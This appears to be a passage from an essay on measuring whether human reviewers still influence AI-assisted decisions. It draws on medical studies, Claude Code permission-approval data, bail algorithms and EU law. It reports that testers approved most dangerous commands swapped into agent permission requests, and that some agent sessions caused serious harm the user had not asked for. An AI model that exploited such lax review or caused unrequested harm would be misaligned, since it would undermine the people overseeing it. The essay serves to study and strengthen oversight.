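In a larger simulation with 223 health professionals, wrong AI advice reduced accuracy below what people achieved without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review that describes this study, adds that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check. Explanations of the AI's reasoning don't consistently help and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

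*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) had physicians make a diagnosis, see a language model's response and then answer again. When the response was biased, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse. The estimated odds ratio was 46, but its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 6 to almost 5,900, so the size of the effect is essentially unknown. The result also groups physicians whose answers got worse, who may have been misled, with those whose answers stayed the same, who may have sensibly ignored the model. Physicians tended to rate the biased responses as neutral or poor, so many may have noticed a problem.

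### Trials where reviewers helped

People and AI did better together in two randomised trials published in 2026. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students who used a language model diagnosed rheumatic diseases more accurately than either students without one or the model alone. Students who had copied the model's answers would only have matched its accuracy, so this comparison measures what the students contributed.

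*A large language model for complex cardiology care* tested AMIE, a medical language model, as an aid to general cardiologists. The cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations (false statements) in 6.5 percent of its responses. They usually identified the hallucinations, and doctor and model together made fewer errors overall. But the trial didn't directly test AMIE alone, so it can't show how much the cardiologists improved on the model.

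These results are compatible with the experiments that used wrong advice. Dratsch's group made 30 percent of its later suggestions wrong to study how people handle errors, whereas the trials measured overall performance. A reviewer can miss most errors and still improve overall performance. For example, if a model is wrong in 6.5 percent of cases, a reviewer who corrects a third of the errors and changes no correct answers will lower the error rate to 4.3 percent.

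### Permission requests from AI agents

AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands and editing files, can ask for dozens or hundreds of approvals a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the AI company's programming agent, approve 97 percent of its permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with these requests switched off.

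Anthropic thinks such a high approval rate suggests many users approve commands without reviewing them. But most commands are probably safe. If only one in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of commands.

Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the study was measuring. Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, in which an automated check replaces most human approvals. The table, calculated from the published totals, shows how often the testers and auto mode agreed.

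| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers alone stopped 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands. If they had reviewed every command alongside the automated check, the two together would have stopped only six more commands than the check alone, raising the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The influence of human approval therefore depends on the other checks in place.

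The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked also dropped as they saw more requests, from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

This measures influence directly, but developers may be more careful with their own code than paid testers were in an artificial environment. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product. It reports a similar pattern in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3 percent involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because a model graded the harm and the two groups of users may have been doing different work.

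Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of its individual permission requests. Their judgment may therefore have more effect at the planning stage, but a rejection rate doesn't show whether the rejections changed the final code.

### Fewer approvals with more supervision

A fall in approvals doesn't always mean that people are paying less attention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between one instruction and its next stop.

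Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. An indicator based on approvals would show less human involvement, even though these users may be watching more actively.

The Decoder, a technology news site, instead reported that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both readings fit the data, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but more than 90 percent of turns still ran without interruption.

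Only some interruptions are corrections. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in about 32 percent and changed the requirements in 5 percent. Another 17 percent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent because the user already had enough help to continue alone.

Anthropic offers other explanations for the pattern. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more human input, and the default settings steer new users towards approving each action. Software is easier to test than most kinds of work, so people in other fields may not be able to supervise in this way. The study shows that approvals and interruptions can move in opposite directions, but human influence is still only inferred.

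People can also influence an agent by answering its questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason it stopped, in 35 percent of cases, was to offer a choice between approaches. The user's choice could change the whole result, but a count of approvals or interruptions might miss it.

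People can also intervene less while results improve. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic staff went from an average of 5.4 interventions per session to 3.3, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. They may have intervened less because the agent made fewer mistakes or because they became less attentive.

Some people adjust their supervision to the stakes. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who runs three or four sessions at once without approving each action, and goes back to manual review when the work affects other teams. This is one example from a company promoting its product, but it illustrates how someone could approve far fewer actions and still review the ones that matter most to other people.

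### Fewer people or less influence per person

A headcount doesn't measure how much influence each participant has. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) offers some evidence on what each person contributes, based on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026.

For each session, a model listed the meaningful decisions and judged whether the user or Claude had made them. On average, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

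This is a closer measure of influence than an approval rate, but it counts planning decisions that almost anyone would have made, such as asking Claude to fix an obvious bug. The figures also depend on the model's reading of the transcripts.

The user's knowledge seems to affect the result. Verified success, which requires evidence such as passing tests, occurred in 15 percent of sessions with novices and 28–33 percent of sessions with users rated intermediate or better. The comparison adjusts for the type and estimated value of the work, the month, the subject and the user's broad occupation. However, a model judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so users may have looked more expert because their sessions went well.

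Counting instructions would give the wrong impression of these users. Experts gave about one instruction for every 12 actions Claude took, compared with one for every five among novices, but the experts' sessions succeeded more often.

The number of engineers can be just as misleading. Anthropic reports that at business customers that adopted auto mode, its users submit about 25 percent more pull requests (proposed sets of changes to shared code). If this reflects a real gain in productivity, a team could submit the same number with 20 percent fewer engineers. But the most productive engineers may simply have been more likely to adopt auto mode.

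An invented team shows why staff numbers need to be separated from influence per person:

| | Before AI | Fewer engineers | Less influence per engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Code changes a year | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Changes where human judgment altered the result | 300 | 300 | 60 |
| Altered results per engineer | 30 | 37.5 | 6 |

The team that keeps all its influence shrinks, while the team that loses four-fifths of its influence stays the same size. Anthropic's studies can't show which pattern is more common because they don't measure the size of engineering teams or what people find when they review code.

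The older cases show how human influence on each file can fall when work grows faster than staff. Most of the mortgage servicers that regulators examined had too few people to check documents properly. The former Cigna executive who led development of the denial system said that reviewing every rejection by hand would have meant hiring many more doctors. One Cigna doctor instead signed about 60,000 denials in a month.

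The number of files per person is therefore a better warning sign than signatures or staff alone. But it would also rise if one engineer supervised many agents well, rejecting bad plans and stepping in when necessary. To distinguish that engineer from someone who approves everything, an observer needs to know what each changed.

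## How to test whether an indicator still tracks influence

Auditors have long had to find out whether people who sign documents also check them. Under the standard for US auditors set out in the SEC's *PCAOB Rulemaking* (2004), a signature on a payment voucher didn't prove that the signer had read it carefully, or at all. If the other evidence was weak, the auditor had to redo the check, for example by recalculating prices and totals. The current standard, the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, ranks four kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents and redoing the check. Counting signatures is a form of inspecting documents.

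An organisation that uses AI can measure what its reviewers change. It can have people decide cases again without the AI's output, insert known errors, withhold the AI's advice at random, or compare the outcomes of overridden and accepted recommendations.

### Deciding again without the AI's output

The organisation draws a random sample of finished files and removes the AI's draft and the first reviewer's decision. A second reviewer decides each case from the original evidence. The organisation then counts how often the second reviewer's decision differs from the AI's recommendation.

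Suppose second reviewers, reading independently, disagree with the AI on 20 of 200 files, or 10 percent, while the regular reviewers change the outcome of only 0.5 percent of files. In the model of influence per signature, q × d × c, the 10 percent is a direct estimate of q. Dividing the rate of changed outcomes by q gives d × c, the chance that a disagreement surfaces and has an effect, which here is roughly one in twenty.

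Any two competent people would have some of those disagreements. In English breast screening, two people read each mammogram. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared centres where the second reader could see the first reader's decision with centres where it was hidden. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman for more tests, second readers disagreed 38.6 percent of the time if they couldn't see that decision and 33.0 percent if they could. Seeing it seems to have removed about a seventh of the disagreements. An office should therefore give some files to two independent reviewers, to learn how much people differ from each other as well as from the AI.

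The mammogram study covered more than 1.1 million women but wasn't randomised. First readers also recalled slightly fewer women where the second reader was blinded, so the centres probably differed in other ways.

Independent review doesn't establish who was right. The second reviewer may also take more care than usual because they know the file is part of an audit. In that case, q describes careful judgment rather than that of a tired reviewer.

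### Inserting known errors

To measure whether reviewers notice mistakes, staff prepare drafts with known errors, mix them into the normal queue and record which ones the reviewers stop. Staff must intercept any flawed drafts the reviewers miss before anyone acts on them. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands worked this way.

Airports test their security officers every day with software that adds the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the officer reports it. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million such images from one European airport. Officers who caught more of them were also more likely to catch real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle through. But officers scored higher on the projected images than in the smuggling tests, where they caught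 79 percent of the items. The projected-image score is a good way to compare officers or years, but it overstates how many real threats officers would find.

To interpret a catch rate, the organisation also has to record how often reviewers reject sound drafts, because a reviewer who rejects 30 percent of all files at random will stop about 30 percent of the inserted errors. The airport's system couldn't supply the rejection rate for sound drafts.

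The number of inserted errors also matters. People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear, so a queue full of inserted errors makes reviewers more alert than usual. The airport added threats to 2.9 percent of bags.

### The sampling arithmetic

If reviewers catch 60 of 200 inserted errors, the catch rate p is 0.30. Its standard error is:

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.30 × 0.70 / 200) = 0.032

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95 percent margin of about 6 points, so the true rate probably lies between 24 and 36 percent. Halving the margin takes four times as many errors. The margin is about 13 points with 50 errors and about 3 points with 800.

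The margin depends on how many errors the organisation inserts and hardly at all on how many files it handles. A large agency therefore needs a sample about the same size as a small agency's, so the test takes relatively little effort where the volume of AI work is greatest.

The formula assumes that catches are independent. If ten reviewers see 20 errors each and some reviewers are much better than others, the 200 results contain less information about reviewers in general than 200 independent results would. To account for this, statisticians multiply the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of errors per reviewer and ρ is the correlation between results from the same reviewer. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.1, the margin grows from 6 to about 11 points.

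Twenty errors are also too few to measure one reviewer's catch rate precisely. If a reviewer catches 6 of 20, the estimated rate is 30%, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. At the airport, Buser and colleagues found that about 100 images per officer allowed a rough comparison between individuals if the images were hard enough. Decisions with consequences for an officer, such as compulsory retraining, required about twice as many.

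Repeating the test can expose a decline that the signature count doesn't show. In this invented office, reviewers sign the same number of files every half-year.

| Half-year | Files signed | Errors caught, of 200 | Catch rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 60 | 30% | 24–36% |
| 2 | 10,000 | 52 | 26% | 20–32% |
| 3 | 10,000 | 44 | 22% | 16–28% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 36 | 18% | 13–23% |

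The rate falls by 12 points between the first half-year and the last, with a margin of error of about 8 points, so the decline is probably real. But the difference between any two neighbouring half-years could easily be due to chance, so an organisation that only compared each result with the previous one might never notice the decline.

This works only if the errors stay equally hard to catch. One solution is to write all 800 in advance and divide them at random among the four rounds, so that no reviewer sees the same error twice. But the AI may change in the meantime, and the new system's mistakes may not resemble the ones the errors were modelled on. A good catch rate on the old errors would then be weak evidence that reviewers can catch the new ones.

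### Withholding the advice at random

The organisation can also randomise whether a reviewer sees the AI's recommendation, and record the recommendation in every case. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, did this with a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, who was choosing whether to release people on a signature or demand cash bail. A risk-assessment formula produced a recommendation for each of 1,891 hearings, and the judge saw it in about half of them.

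The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9 percent of hearings where the judge couldn't see it and 75.5 percent of those where the judge could, a difference of 5.6 points with a margin of error of about 4 points. Seeing the recommendation therefore changed at least one decision in 18 but didn't make the decisions more accurate. The share could be higher because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

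Strictly speaking, this measures the machine's influence on the person. But the judge still went against the visible advice in a quarter of the hearings, which is hard to reconcile with rubber-stamping. If agreement had risen from 70 percent to nearly 100, the judge's own view would have made almost no difference to the decisions.

The design is weak because the judge had the advice in only some cases. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) raises this objection to the same kind of trial, because a judge who sees a score in every second case may behave differently from one who always sees it.

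Habits also change over months of use. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with repeated exposure. They propose trials that give some people the advice throughout, give others none, and start or stop it for the rest at staggered dates.

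| Reviewer's history with the AI | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 80% |
| Has it for the first time today | 88% |
| Has had it all year | 83% |
| Had it all year, lost it today | 74% |

An ordinary trial would compare the first and third rows and report a gain of 3 points, but the immediate gain was 8 points, and habituation has since removed 5. The last row is the worrying one for human influence because these reviewers now do 6 points worse on their own than people who never used the AI. They therefore have less independent judgment to contribute. Wang and Baiocchi call this difference the skilling effect.

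### Comparing overridden and accepted cases

The remaining test is whether the changes people make lead to better results. The organisation follows up cases where reviewers overrode the AI and cases where they accepted its advice, and compares how they turned out.

Comparing judges with an algorithm on bail decisions is difficult because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have committed a crime if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large US city where judges were assigned to cases almost at random. They used the differences between strict and lenient judges to estimate the missing outcomes, then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate.

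One study found that 90 percent of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 percent did no better than random choice. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm. Skilled and unskilled judges overrode it at similar rates, so nobody could have used a judge's override rate to tell which kind they were.

In Wisconsin, by contrast, the algorithm alone tended to do worse than the judge, perhaps partly because its advice was harsher. It recommended cash bail in more than a third of cases, while the judge working alone imposed it in a quarter. Ben-Michael's group counted the resulting unnecessary bail as errors, while Angelova's group held the release rate fixed. The two groups also studied different algorithms, and the Wisconsin data come from a single judge.

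Outcome comparisons measure whether people's influence improves decisions, not how much influence they have. A judge who overrides the AI at random has a lot of influence, but it is harmful. The method also requires an agreed goal. Bail law supplies one, but no later event would show whether a curator or an AI was right about a museum's next exhibition.

### What tree-ring research adds

Few organisations can run all these tests every week. Between tests, they will rely on indicators that are easier to collect, such as minutes spent per file. They can calibrate these indicators against the test results, much as researchers calibrate tree rings against thermometer readings.

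If an office uses its 2027 tests to estimate how review time relates to the catch rate, it should check that estimate on 2028 tests that it left out of the fit. It should also compare the errors with those of a constant guess, as the RE and CE scores do for tree rings. The office should check the long-term trend as well, because review time might follow the catch rate closely from week to week, since reviewers rush in busy weeks, and still fail to reflect a slow loss of attention over two years.

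Sampling has to continue. Much of the early northern wood was collected too soon to show whether the divergence would last. Similarly, an office that tested its reviewers only once, when the AI was new, would not know whether its results still held. AS 2201 lists changes in key personnel and in the volume or nature of transactions among the reasons to look for more evidence, and a new AI model is an equally good reason.

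Using indicators that fail for different reasons also helps. Reviewers may learn to recognise inserted errors, but they can't tell which files someone will decide again next month. Successful appeals are another indicator, though they miss people who never appeal. If the catch rate holds steady while independent reviewers find more and more bad decisions, the inserted errors have probably become too easy to spot.

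Finally, the organisation should publish the periods that don't fit, instead of leaving them out as the 1999 temperature graph did.

### Legal tests of real involvement

European law already distinguishes real reviewers from nominal ones. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Under guidance that the EU's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, a company can't escape this rule by hiring someone merely to sign. Oversight must be more than a "token gesture", and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies automated results without any influence on them doesn't count as a reviewer.

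AS 2201 likewise tells auditors to establish whether the person performing a check has the authority and competence to do it effectively.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a low score from SCHUFA, which argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. This finding is evidence about outcomes, but withholding the score at random would test more rigorously whether it influences them.

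Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. These abilities are conditions for influence, but a system could provide all of them while the people overseeing it approve everything.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. An amending regulation that appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, postponed the Act's high-risk rules. Another firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, shows that these rules include Article 14. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include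 credit scoring and hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards were late, and most of the standards were still unfinished in October.

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, doubts that rules of this kind work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. Worse, Green argued, the promise of oversight makes flawed systems easier to adopt and shifts the blame to front-line staff. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adoption.

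The tests described here could supply that evidence. They don't address Green's other concern, that algorithms shouldn't do some tasks at all, because reviewers might catch most of an algorithm's errors even in those tasks.

### Where the analogy fails

Influence can't be measured directly, the way a thermometer measures temperature. Even a well-run test gives a catch rate or a rate of disagreement, which are closer to influence than a signature is but are still proxies. All four tests also focus on individual cases, so they miss the influence of whoever wrote the rules.

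Offices are easier to study than forests in one respect. An organisation can hide the AI's advice and see what changes, but nobody can rerun the summer of 1960 with more sunlight to see how the trees would have grown.

A bigger problem is the lack of a baseline. Tree-ring researchers have decades of readings from before the divergence, but few offices inserted errors into their files to test reviewers before adopting AI. Most therefore can't tell whether a catch rate of 30 percent is a sharp decline or what reviewers always managed. Offices that still work without AI could run the tests now. Others could try them on old drafts written by people, though their reviewers may already have changed.

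People also react to being measured. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that just before a re-election vote, judges were much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior returned to normal afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed. Scrutiny temporarily made these judges defer more, so a test that reviewers know about could reduce the independence it is meant to measure.

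Reviewers can also learn to spot the tests. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 airport officers rated 600 images with added threats, and 34 percent of the images seemed to have a visual flaw or show an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65 percent of threats added to loose items in trays but only 8 percent of those added to bags. At the airport Buser's group studied, average scores rose over four years, but the group couldn't tell whether the officers had improved or had learned to recognize the images. US auditors are supposed to vary their tests each year so that nobody can predict them.

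Reviewer time limits which tests are practical. In the hypothetical office with 10,000 AI drafts, reviewers have 20,000 minutes. Deciding 200 files again at 20 minutes each would take 4,000 minutes, a fifth of that time. Reviewing 200 drafts with inserted errors at the usual two minutes each would take 400 minutes, plus the time needed to write the errors.

Independent review can also be worthwhile in its own right. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports that, in a Dutch screening programme, a blinded second reading of 99,013 mammograms found 82 cancers in addition to the first reader's 616. The second reading also led to 530 further recalls of women in whom screening found no cancer.

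A low score doesn't always mean that people have lost influence against their will, because delegation can be a choice. Suppose a town council lets an AI system approve all garden sheds under a certain size. Nobody reviews the permits, so every test of reviewers would give zero, but the councillors have decided what the system does. The relevant test is whether they can still change it. They could lower the size limit and check that the system's decisions change to match, or have staff decide a month's applications to see whether they still know how. If either test fails, the council no longer has the control it thought it had.
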